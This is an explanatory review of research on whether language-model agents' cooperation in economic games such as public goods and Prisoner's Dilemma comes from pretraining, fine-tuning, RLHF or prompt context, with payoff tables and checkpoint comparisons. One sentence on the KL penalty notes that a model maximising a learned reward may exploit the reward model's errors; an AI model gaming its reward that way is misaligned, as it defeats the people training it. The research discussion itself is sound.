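# Why language-model agents cooperate and work in simulated economies: training or context

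## The possible causes of an agent's economic choices

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to make its decisions. The program describes a situation in words and carries out the action named in the model's reply. Economists and computer scientists have placed these agents in experimental economics games and in larger simulations of markets and societies. The agents often share money, contribute to common projects or keep working when a purely self-interested player would not. Many researchers credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's judgements of which answers are better, and some think it has made the models nicer than people. But the behaviour could also come from other parts of training, or from what the agent reads just before it chooses.

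Suppose an agent and two other players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.8 and divides it equally among all three, including anyone who contributed nothing. The agent says it will contribute.

Some possible causes act through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model may have learned from web text in which people praise sharing, from example answers that its developers collected, from human ratings that favoured generous replies, or from practice on problems with checkable answers. It may also have memorised a published account of the game. Other causes act through the context, which is everything the model reads before it decides: its role and goal, the payoffs, the names of the two actions and their order on the page, the record of earlier rounds, and any older memories that the program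 has looked up. Chance also affects the choice, because a model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 20 answers to each one-shot question in *CoopShift*, a comparison of models at successive stages of training.

### What self-interest predicts

The agent is playing a public goods game, in which it loses money by contributing, whatever the others do. Each unit it contributes becomes 1.8 units, which are split equally among the three players. The agent gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, while the group as a whole gains 0.8. Liu and colleagues use these numbers as their worked example.

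| The agent's action | Neither of the others contributes | One of the others contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In every column, a player gets 0.4 more by keeping than by contributing. Three players who care only about their own payoff from this round will therefore keep their units and end with 1.0 each. If all three had contributed, each would have had 1.8. Economists call this a social dilemma: each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if none do.

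The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known social dilemma for two players. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a test of how much wording influences language models. It uses the payoffs below, with the agent's payoff first in each pair.

| The agent's action | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

Defecting earns 10 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 2 against a defector. Two defectors nevertheless get only 3 each.

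Researchers summarise play in both games by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which the agent takes the cooperative action. A model that chose between two actions by coin toss would cooperate about 50% of the time, so a rate near 50% may reflect noise rather than a tendency to cooperate.

Repetition can give even a selfish agent a reason to contribute. Suppose the other two players contribute until someone keeps a unit, then never contribute again. An agent that keeps its unit gains 0.4 once but loses 0.8 in every later round, so a selfish agent does better by contributing if the chance of another round is above one third. Liu and colleagues told their models in repeated play that this chance was 99%, so contributing there is compatible with self-interest. In a separate test, they told the models that the current round was the last, which removes the selfish reason to contribute.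 Averaged over seven model families and three stages of training, the models still contributed in 73.7% of those decisions, which calls for some other explanation.

### How training sets the weights

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name and then goes on to Florida's governor, an act of Congress and some calendar facts, because it is continuing a document rather than answering a question.

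A base model could learn ordinary social preferences, including preferences about sharing money, before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that the training text contains people reasoning about what to buy, how to bargain and how many hours to work, along with most published social science. The model could also learn the results of famous experiments from this text, and Horton and colleagues warn that a model which repeats memorised findings can make a fragile simulation look robust.

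Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, still by predicting the next token. The early recipe that Lambert describes used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million. If the examples are helpful and considerate in tone, SFT alone could teach the model a cooperative manner.

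Preference optimisation works from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In RLHF proper, developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward model R should satisfy

P(answer A preferred to answer B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

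Only the difference in scores counts. A gap of 1 means that the annotator should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by making high-scoring answers more likely, in order to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, which is often the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty: a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

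Because of the penalty, a model's cooperation rate after RLHF depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Lambert derives the exact solution of this objective, in which the probability of each answer equals its probability under the starting model, times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the only possible answers are "contribute" and "keep", the reward for contributing is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.25. The odds of contributing then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A starting model that contributed half the time ends at 88%, while one that contributed 10% of the time ends at 45%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the result still depends on the starting model. The reward also depends on the prompt. For example, annotators might well favour generosity in a question about friends and toughness in a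 question about a business deal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces human judgement with a test. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert reports that many developers have dropped the KL penalty in these runs, so the model can move further from its starting point. A mathematics checker does not reward generosity or selfishness, but the habit of long calculation that it encourages could carry over into games.

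Authors often use "RLHF" to mean post-training in general. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT named RLHF as its training method, and in early 2023 most of the interest in post-training was in RLHF. Lambert writes that the term has since become "synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". He sometimes uses it loosely himself, as when he presents Tülu 3 as a recipe in which RLHF plays a major role, although the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) released from its preference stage is labelled DPO. Of the seven "aligned" checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested, only two had RLHF in the strict sense as their last stage. Four had gone through DPO, and one, a model for mathematics, had gone through reinforcement learning.

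Comparing finished models from different developers does not help much to identify what causes an agent's economic choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that model families differ in their sensitivity to wording, and listed the alignment method, the mix of training data and the architecture among the possible reasons.

### What the scaffold puts in the context

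The program around the model is its scaffold. It builds the context, stores memories and carries out the actions. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, a framework for simulations with language-model agents, express the division of labour in one line:

action ~ π( · | observation, memory; configuration).

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action. The observation is the information the environment provides at this step, the memory is what the scaffold has kept from earlier steps, and the configuration is the agent's fixed identity. An experimenter can set the configuration by writing a prompt or by loading a small set of additional weights, so an agent's "personality" may come from either context or training.

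*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical scaffold for a simulated economy of 100 households. Once a month, the scaffold gives the model, GPT-3.5, a name, an age, a job offer with a wage, and current prices, taxes and savings. The model returns a number between 0 and 1 for its willingness to work, and the scaffold randomly sets whether the agent works, using that number as the probability. At the end of each quarter, the scaffold prompts the model to reflect on the economy and includes the reflection in later prompts.

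Contexts of this kind have seven main parts.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Who the agent is supposed to be | Li and colleagues: a name, an age and a job |
| Goal | What the agent should aim for | Liu and colleagues: the most points over the long run |
| Rules | Players, payoffs, how the game ends | Liu and colleagues: a 99% chance of another round |
| Action menu | The allowed choices and their labels | Contribute or keep |
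| Recent history | The latest rounds of play | Liu and colleagues: at most 2 or at most 40 rounds |
| Retrieved memories | Older records that a scoring rule picks from a store | Kuroki and colleagues: relevant past interactions |
| Output format | The form of the reply | Liu and colleagues: a rationale, then an action label |

Any of these causes can influence an agent's decision, sometimes by design. When an agent in EconAgent has not worked for a month, it reads in its next prompt that it "became unemployed" and has a job offer. Li and colleagues write that this wording makes the agent more inclined to work. A high rate of work in their simulated economy therefore has at least one known cause outside the model's weights.

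History differs from the other possible causes because the agents' own choices help produce it. In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model, so changing the model also changes each player's partners, and therefore the history it receives on its next turn. To compare two models on equal terms, an experimenter has to give both the same history.

### Tendency, artefact or interaction

One explanation of the contribution is that training has given the model's weights a tendency to favour cooperation. If so, the cooperation rate should stay roughly the same when an experimenter changes the role, the wording or the history but keeps the payoffs fixed. The rival explanation is that something in the context causes the contribution, perhaps the word "friends" in the instructions or a record of generous partners. In that case, cooperation should disappear when the experimenter removes that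 feature and return when the experimenter restores it.

There is some evidence for both a stable tendency and an effect of context. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde, Berker and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar their partners' decision-making was to their own. Models differed drastically in their response, but some recent ones behaved consistently across several cooperation problems, payoffs and framings, as a tendency would predict. *Same Game, Different Story* provides evidence for context. It defines robustness as an unchanged distribution of actions when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't, and estimates that a story about sharing with friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a story about business. The estimate is based on reconstructed published rates for three models rather than new games, so its direction is more reliable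 than its size. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured how much weight models give to another player's payoff, and found that this weight changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. It describes such results as "task-conditioned profiles" rather than stable preferences.

The effects of both training and context can appear in a single experiment. Horton and colleagues had models divide money between themselves and another player. Models told to care about equality chose equal splits, models told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and models told to be selfish took the most for themselves. With no such instruction, some models chose the efficient split and others the selfish one. The instructions explain why a given model's choices changed, but not why models differed without them.

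If an agent cooperates at the same rate however the prompt is changed, that tendency could come from pretraining, SFT or RLHF, and researchers can only tell which by comparing checkpoints. It is also hard to know when they have changed the prompt enough to rule out its influence. Kuroki and colleagues argue that researchers cannot distinguish an agent's intrinsic traits from artefacts of a particular task until they can move the agent from one environment to another.

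A third possibility is that training determines how a model responds to context. The invented cooperation rates below illustrate each of the three explanations for one base model and its post-trained version, with neutral wording and with wording about friends.

| Explanation | Base, neutral | Base, friends | Post-trained, neutral | Post-trained, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency from post-training | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
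| Artefact of the wording | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Interaction | 40% | 45% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the friendly wording adds 5 points before post-training and 30 points after it. The 25-point difference comes from post-training and the wording together, so a study that varies only the model or only the prompt cannot detect it.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern in a game where three players draw on a common resource and cooperate by taking less. They gave every checkpoint the same records of past play and changed only whether the instructions said that the round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The likely further round raised restraint by an average of 6 points in the base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after further preference or reward training. Results varied widely across model families (the standard deviation of the 25-point increase was about 21 points),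 and all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In the public goods game, the same change in instructions raised the average contribution rate by 2.5 points after SFT and lowered it by 3.9 after the further training, but both shifts were smaller than the spread across families.

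## Comparisons with human players

The belief that RLHF makes agents cooperative developed from studies that compared finished chat models with people. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on two games often used in economics experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, GPT-3.5 also tended more towards fair splits than people did.

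Brookins and DeBacker ran these simulations in June 2023. Their abstract reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated at a rate 28 points above the human rate. It describes preferences "embedded" in the model but doesn't mention RLHF or any other part of training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) nevertheless cites the paper as showing that GPT-4 cooperates in a human-like way, "attributed to RLHF-induced prosociality".

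The RLHF explanation was a natural guess, and Park and colleagues, who built a simulated town of agents in 2023, also suspected that instruction tuning had made their agents too agreeable. A researcher named Bauer considered other causes too, according to The Next Web (2023), and thought GPT might have picked up its human-like traits from self-supervised learning (the method used in pretraining), the selection of its data or human feedback.

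### Repeated games

A one-shot game shows only a model's first move. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three chat models (GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3) play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 across games. They prompted each model to get as many points as possible in the long run and showed it the last ten rounds. They also quizzed the models on the rules, the record of play and the scores. Accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%, so misunderstanding the game probably explains little of how the models played.

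The three models behaved quite differently. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with an opponent that cooperated 40% of the time or less, but its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate passed 60%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20–40% of rounds even with mostly hostile opponents, but never reached full cooperation with friendly ones. Llama 3 cooperated nearly all the time with the opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent.

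Llama 3's play resembled Grim Trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the opponent defects once and then always defecting. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so a strict Grim Trigger player would cooperate in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. A low cooperation rate in this experiment can therefore come from a player that starts by cooperating and never defects first.

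Fontana and colleagues tested no human players themselves, but compared the models with strategies that earlier experiments had found in people. Most people had defected throughout when conditions discouraged cooperation. When conditions favoured it, they had mixed Grim Trigger (cooperating until the opponent defects, then always defecting) with tit for tat (copying the opponent's last move). Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 looked nicer than people because they played something like Grim Trigger with hostile opponents and cooperated steadily with friendly ones. But the conditions don't match, because the human experiments varied the payoffs and the chance of another round, whereas Fontana and colleagues varied the opponent's behaviour.

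In their own explanation, Fontana and colleagues write of the models' "inherent biases" and suggest that Llama 2 is biased toward positive ideas over negative ones. They don't mention RLHF. They use this bias to explain an odd result against an opponent that always defected. With the full record of play in its prompt, Llama 2 switched to defection within 5 to 10 rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperating and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, it kept defecting. They think Llama 2 also had trouble using long prompts. Whatever the reason, the weights were the same in both conditions, so the length of the record must have made the difference, although it had no such effect on Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

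Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a chat model that was much less forgiving. They had five models play 1,224 two-player games from six families, each lasting ten rounds. GPT-4 scored best overall, and did well in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type largely by defecting. In the main version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 8 points each and two defectors got 5 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. GPT-4 started by cooperating, but when its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

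This behaviour persisted through most changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options and expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation occurred in at most 10% of rounds in every version except two that used coins. But GPT-4 began to forgive when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When they told it exactly what its partner would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most points against a partner who will cooperate regardless.

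GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round. They suggest that training on next-token prediction, a different part of training from RLHF, had left it focused on the immediate context, but they did not test this. They also remark on the contrast between such selfish play and the effort that goes into training models to be benevolent assistants. The study included 195 people, but they all played against GPT-4 and not each other, so it gives no human cooperation rate to compare with GPT-4's.

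The same model can look very cooperative in one study and very uncooperative in another. In Fontana and colleagues' study, a version of Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds with almost all opponents. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had the same version play 50 rounds against a copy of itself, asking only for the name of an action, and it cooperated in every round. A strategy like Grim Trigger could produce both results, because two copies that start by cooperating would never trigger each other to defect. The prompts also differed. A difference in training cannot explain the difference in cooperation, because both teams used the same post-trained model.

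### Why a gap from people does not identify a cause

The gap that Brookins and DeBacker found was 28 percentage points. Any such gap is the sum of two differences:

model − people = (model − its base model) + (base model − people)

A comparison with people doesn't measure the effect of post-training, which is the difference between the model and its base model. If GPT-3.5's base model would have cooperated 60% of the time with the same prompt, post-training would account for 5 of the 28 points between GPT-3.5 and people. If the base model would have cooperated 20% of the time, it would have been less cooperative than people, and post-training would have raised cooperation by 45 points. Even then, SFT might have caused the whole increase and RLHF none of it.

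The human cooperation rate also depends on the experiment. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave open models prompts written to match established human experiments. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several models exceeded 80%. The careful matching makes this gap harder to attribute to the wording of the instructions, but people and models were still in different positions, because in the simulated version a model with a memory played against one without. Incentives differ too. Akata and colleagues paid their human players a bonus for each point, and a language model has nothing to gain from such a bonus.

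Finished models also differ from one another. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten leading models with human proposers, the players who suggest how to split the money. In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the other player can refuse the split and leave both with nothing. Only five of the models behaved strategically. A single general effect of RLHF on economic choices could not by itself explain this variation, but differences in the data and raters used for RLHF might.

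### Base models predict people better

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares how closely base models and their post-trained versions match human behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they answered.

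The models did not take part in the experiments themselves. They read a transcript, and the researchers recorded how much probability each model gave to the person's actual response at every step. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

score = −(1/N) × Σ log P(response i | everything before it in the transcript)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives a response a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on it, while one that gives it 0.5 scores 0.69.

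Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. They calculated the size of the gap in each experiment as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and then averaged it across experiments.

| Post-trained models | Average gap from the base model (d) |
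|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, all three families | 0.11 |
| Reasoning, all three families | 0.14 |
| Vision, all three families | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small by the usual convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the instruction-tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. The result's consistency is more impressive than its size. The gap also widened across Qwen generations while the base models got better at predicting people.

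One possible reason is that post-training makes models overconfident. People vary in their answers, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will score badly even if that answer is the most common one. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, the post-trained model's top answer should still match people's responses as often as the base model's does, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often. The figures in the table come from plain-text transcripts. Instruction-tuned models did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts into the models' default chat format.

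The study does not show which stage of post-training widened the gap, because "instruction-tuned", "reasoning" and "vision" describe finished models, and developers may have used several training methods on each. Binz and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which they describe as a way to maximise user engagement, draws models away from ordinary human language, and that reasoning training replaces human biases with correct answers. Both ideas are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Centaur predicted people better on tasks outside its training set, by an average of 0.28. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like when that is the goal of the training.

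Describing a participant to the model hardly improved its predictions of that person's behavior. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. Such descriptions may still change a model's average choices, as instructions to be selfish or fair did in experiments by Horton and colleagues.

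### Human-likeness and cooperation

A less human-like model may be either more or less cooperative than people. Suppose that 37% of people cooperate in some game. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 65% and one that gives it 14% will both have an average score of 0.82, although they err in opposite directions. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.66, for a model that gives cooperation a probability of 37%.

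Psych-201 includes economic games. The studies added since its predecessor include seven datasets of this kind, among them a public goods game and the repeated games of Akata and colleagues. Binz and colleagues found a gap between base and post-trained models in every domain, with the largest gaps in psycholinguistics and reasoning. They do not report whether the models expected too much cooperation or too little, so their result is equally compatible with post-training making models too nice or too calculating.

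A model's skill at predicting people is also weak evidence about how it will play. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, a common way for people to share the benefits. From the fifth round, GPT-4 predicted the partner's moves correctly but kept choosing its own preferred option every time. It started taking turns only when the researchers had it think through the possible moves before choosing.

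## The same model before and after post-training

In seven families of open models, Liu and colleagues compared the base model with the checkpoint after SFT and the later "aligned" checkpoint. In long games, the aligned checkpoints cooperated less than the base models on average, and most of the drop had already appeared by the end of SFT. If RLHF and similar methods made agents cooperative, the aligned checkpoints should have cooperated most.

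### The seven games

All 21 checkpoints played seven games with the same 84 sets of payoffs. The games include the public goods game and one in which players draw on a common resource. The donation game is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can pay a cost to benefit the other two. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost, so each player would prefer someone else to do it. In the assurance game, players choose between a safe payoff and a joint project that pays more only if enough players join. In the trust game, an investor can hand over money, which then grows, and two trustees decide whether to send some of it back.

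The Traveler's Dilemma has a range of actions instead of two choices. Two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, with a bonus for the player who named it and an equal penalty for the other. Both do well if they name high amounts, but each gains by going slightly below the other.

The models made one-shot decisions in every game and also played 200 rounds against copies of themselves. In one version of the repeated games, the prompt showed at most the last 2 rounds, and in another, at most the last 40. The models were not told in the prompt that play would stop at round 200. The model wrote a rationale before choosing each action. Liu and colleagues ran every repeated game five times with each set of payoffs.

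### Cooperation in long games

The table gives average cooperation rates across the seven families when the prompt showed up to 40 rounds.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The trust game showed the same order, with the base models highest. Trustees account for two thirds of the weight in its score, so it mostly measures whether they intend to return money. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the base models were lowest. On a scale from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 100 for the highest, their average claim was about 40, compared with 67 after SFT and 62 in the aligned models.

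Less cooperation also meant lower earnings. In a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.8, players' average earnings per round are 1 + 0.8 × the contribution rate. Players average 1.46 per round when the group contributes 58% of the time and 1.30 when it contributes 37% of the time.

Post-trained models also responded more to the payoffs than the base models. When the return on each contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, average contributions fell from about 60% to 57% in the base models, from 43% to 34% in the SFT models, and from 42% to 31% in the aligned models.

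Results differed widely between the families behind these averages. In the public goods game, three of the base models (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1) contributed about 99% of the time. Their average dropped to 37% after SFT and 23% in the aligned checkpoints. In the other four families, the average rose from 28% to 38% and then 47%, so the overall decline in that game comes entirely from the first three. In the common resource and donation games, the other four families also became less cooperative on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that differences between families, rather than between payoff settings, account for about 90% of the variation in the gap between base and SFT in both the public goods and common resource games.

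### The effect of a longer record

The main question in the study is whether post-training changes how agents respond to a longer record of play. Let p(40) be a checkpoint's cooperation rate when it sees up to 40 past rounds, and p(2) its rate when it sees up to 2. The history change is

H = p(40) − p(2).

A negative H means that agents cooperate less when they can see more, which the team had named the memory curse in an earlier study. To compare two stages of training, Liu and colleagues subtract one history change from the other:

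K = H(later stage) − H(earlier stage).

A negative K means the longer record reduces cooperation more at the later stage. For example, if the longer record lowers cooperation by 2 points in a base model and by 12 points after SFT, K is −10 points.

The table gives H for each family in percentage points, averaged over the six two-action games. The base model is listed before the slash and its post-trained versions after it.

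| Family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3/Nemotron | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Llama 3.1/Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.17** | **−8.11** | **−10.93** |

Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less when given the longer record. The decline was larger than the base model's in every family except InternLM2, where it was smaller.

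On average, SFT added 6.93 points to the decline and the later training added another 2.82, so SFT accounts for about 71% of the total. Both estimates are uncertain because there are only seven families. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −13.7 to −0.2 for the change from base to SFT, which barely excludes zero. The interval for the change from SFT to aligned is about −6.9 to +1.2, so these data are not enough to show that preference or reward training made the memory curse worse.

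If SFT causes most of the change, the usual explanation wrongly attributes it to RLHF, a different stage of training. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. An agent that stops cooperating after its partner defects also changes what that partner reads next. If neither readily resumes cooperating, a few defections can grow into a long decline. Post-training may make agents quicker to withdraw or slower to recover, but the team did not measure the two effects separately.

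### One decision and many

The study's best evidence for the RLHF explanation comes from the one-shot public goods game, where aligned models contributed 8.62 percentage points more often than SFT models. The standard deviation across model families was 6.78, so the difference is fairly consistent. In repeated play with the longer record, aligned models contributed 0.77 points less often than SFT models, with a standard deviation of more than 20. That average is close to zero, but some models changed a lot. Zephyr's contribution rate rose by about 35 points between SFT and its aligned checkpoint, while DeepSeekMath's fell by about 32.

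The reversal is clearest in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Aligned models volunteered 2.66 points more often than SFT models in one-shot decisions but 7.25 points less often in repeated play. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven families. It also reversed on average in the common resource game, but less consistently. In the trust game, aligned models were 3.91 points less cooperative than SFT models in one-shot decisions and about equally cooperative in repeated play, so the difference did not reverse.

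A one-shot test can therefore give the wrong idea of how a model will behave in a long simulation, where behavior also depends on how the model and its partners respond to each other.

Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron, through four more stages of reinforcement learning after RLHF. The table shows Nemotron's average cooperation rate in the six games with two actions.

| Checkpoint | One-shot | Last 2 rounds shown | Last 40 rounds shown |
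|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3) | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Programming | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

RLHF raised cooperation by about 12 points in one-shot decisions but lowered it by about 7 points in games with the longer record.

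The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. Although this reward had nothing to do with sharing, the stage raised cooperation in all three columns, by 17 points when 40 rounds were shown. The stage also seems to have made the model less sensitive to incentives. In the five games where all players face the same two choices, the fitted drop in cooperation across the range of payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8, though both figures varied by 6 or 7 points between runs. The model may have learned to treat the rules of the game as an implied request to cooperate, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

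With 40 rounds shown, the cooperation rate fell from 54.5% in the base model to 38.7% during post-training, then recovered to 54.3% in the final model. Someone who compared only the base and final models would miss this change and might conclude that post-training had no effect.

The study's most direct evidence about RLHF itself comes from Nemotron and InternLM2, the two families with RLHF in the strict sense, and it shows no consistent direction. With the longer record, InternLM2's average cooperation rate in the five symmetric games rose from about 41% to 49% after RLHF, while Nemotron's fell from about 46% to 39%.

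### Giving different checkpoints the same record

Because self-play gives each checkpoint a different history, Liu and colleagues also ran tests in which they supplied the history themselves. In one test, they scripted seven patterns of play in which everyone cooperated, nobody did, only the agent did, only its partners did, the players took turns, or the group changed its behaviour after 20 rounds. Each checkpoint then made a single decision after seeing either no history or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one pattern.

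Models showed more restraint in the common resource game when told that another round was likely than when told that the round was the last. The increase was largest in the aligned models. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the same change in instructions lowered claims by 8 points in the base models, 11 after SFT and 18 in the aligned models. In the trust, donation, assurance and Volunteer's games, the average change was at most 3 points. Post-training therefore made models react more strongly to these instructions in some games, but did not make them generally more willing to cooperate for the sake of future rounds.

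Another test measured the effect of seeing any record at all. The researchers saved records from public goods games that SFT and aligned models had played. The records contained past actions, points earned and summaries. The researchers then asked both kinds of checkpoint to make a new decision, with the record either shown or hidden. The prompt included the rules, the role and the round number in both conditions. The models gave 32 answers per record in each condition.

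| Instruction about the future | Checkpoint | Contribution rate with record shown | Effect of showing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another round is likely | SFT | 41.9% | −16.3 points |
| Another round is likely | Aligned | 41.4% | −22.0 points |
| This is the final round | SFT | 35.8% | −15.7 points |
| This is the final round | Aligned | 34.6% | −12.0 points |

Showing the record lowered contributions at both stages. The checkpoints received the same records, so differences in their partners cannot explain this. The record lowered contributions even in the final round, where a selfish agent should keep its unit whatever the others have done. This suggests that the models were reacting to past behaviour itself, perhaps repaying defection with defection.

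The record reduced contributions more in the aligned models than in the SFT models when another round was likely, and less when the round was the last. The 97.5% interval for this reversal runs from about −24 to +2 points, so it may be due to chance. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, which could have its own effect. Most importantly, the test did not include base models, so it shows that post-trained models react to records but not that post-training caused this reaction.

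### Were the base models answering at random?

The comparison with base models is informative only if the base models' answers reflect the game. On average, they cooperated 58% of the time in the public goods game and 54% in the donation game. Both rates are close to chance, and they barely changed with the payoffs.

Random answers from base models could produce the main results even if post-training didn't change how models make their other decisions. Suppose a base model picks an action at random in 80% of decisions and contributes in 10% of the others. It would contribute in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of decisions overall. If post-training only stopped the random answers, that rate would drop to 10%. Random answers would also make the memory curse harder to detect. If a longer record lowered cooperation by 10 points in the decisions that did depend on the game, the overall rate would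 fall by only 2 points.

Hardly any of the base models cooperated at a rate near the average, so the averages describe them poorly. These are their individual rates with 40 rounds shown.

| Base model | Public goods | Common resource | Donation | Volunteer's | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 91% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | 98% | 84% | 89% | 98% | 99% |
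| Mistral | 48% | 63% | 48% | 51% | 73% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 48% | 2% | 57% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 26% | 1% | 91% | 100% |

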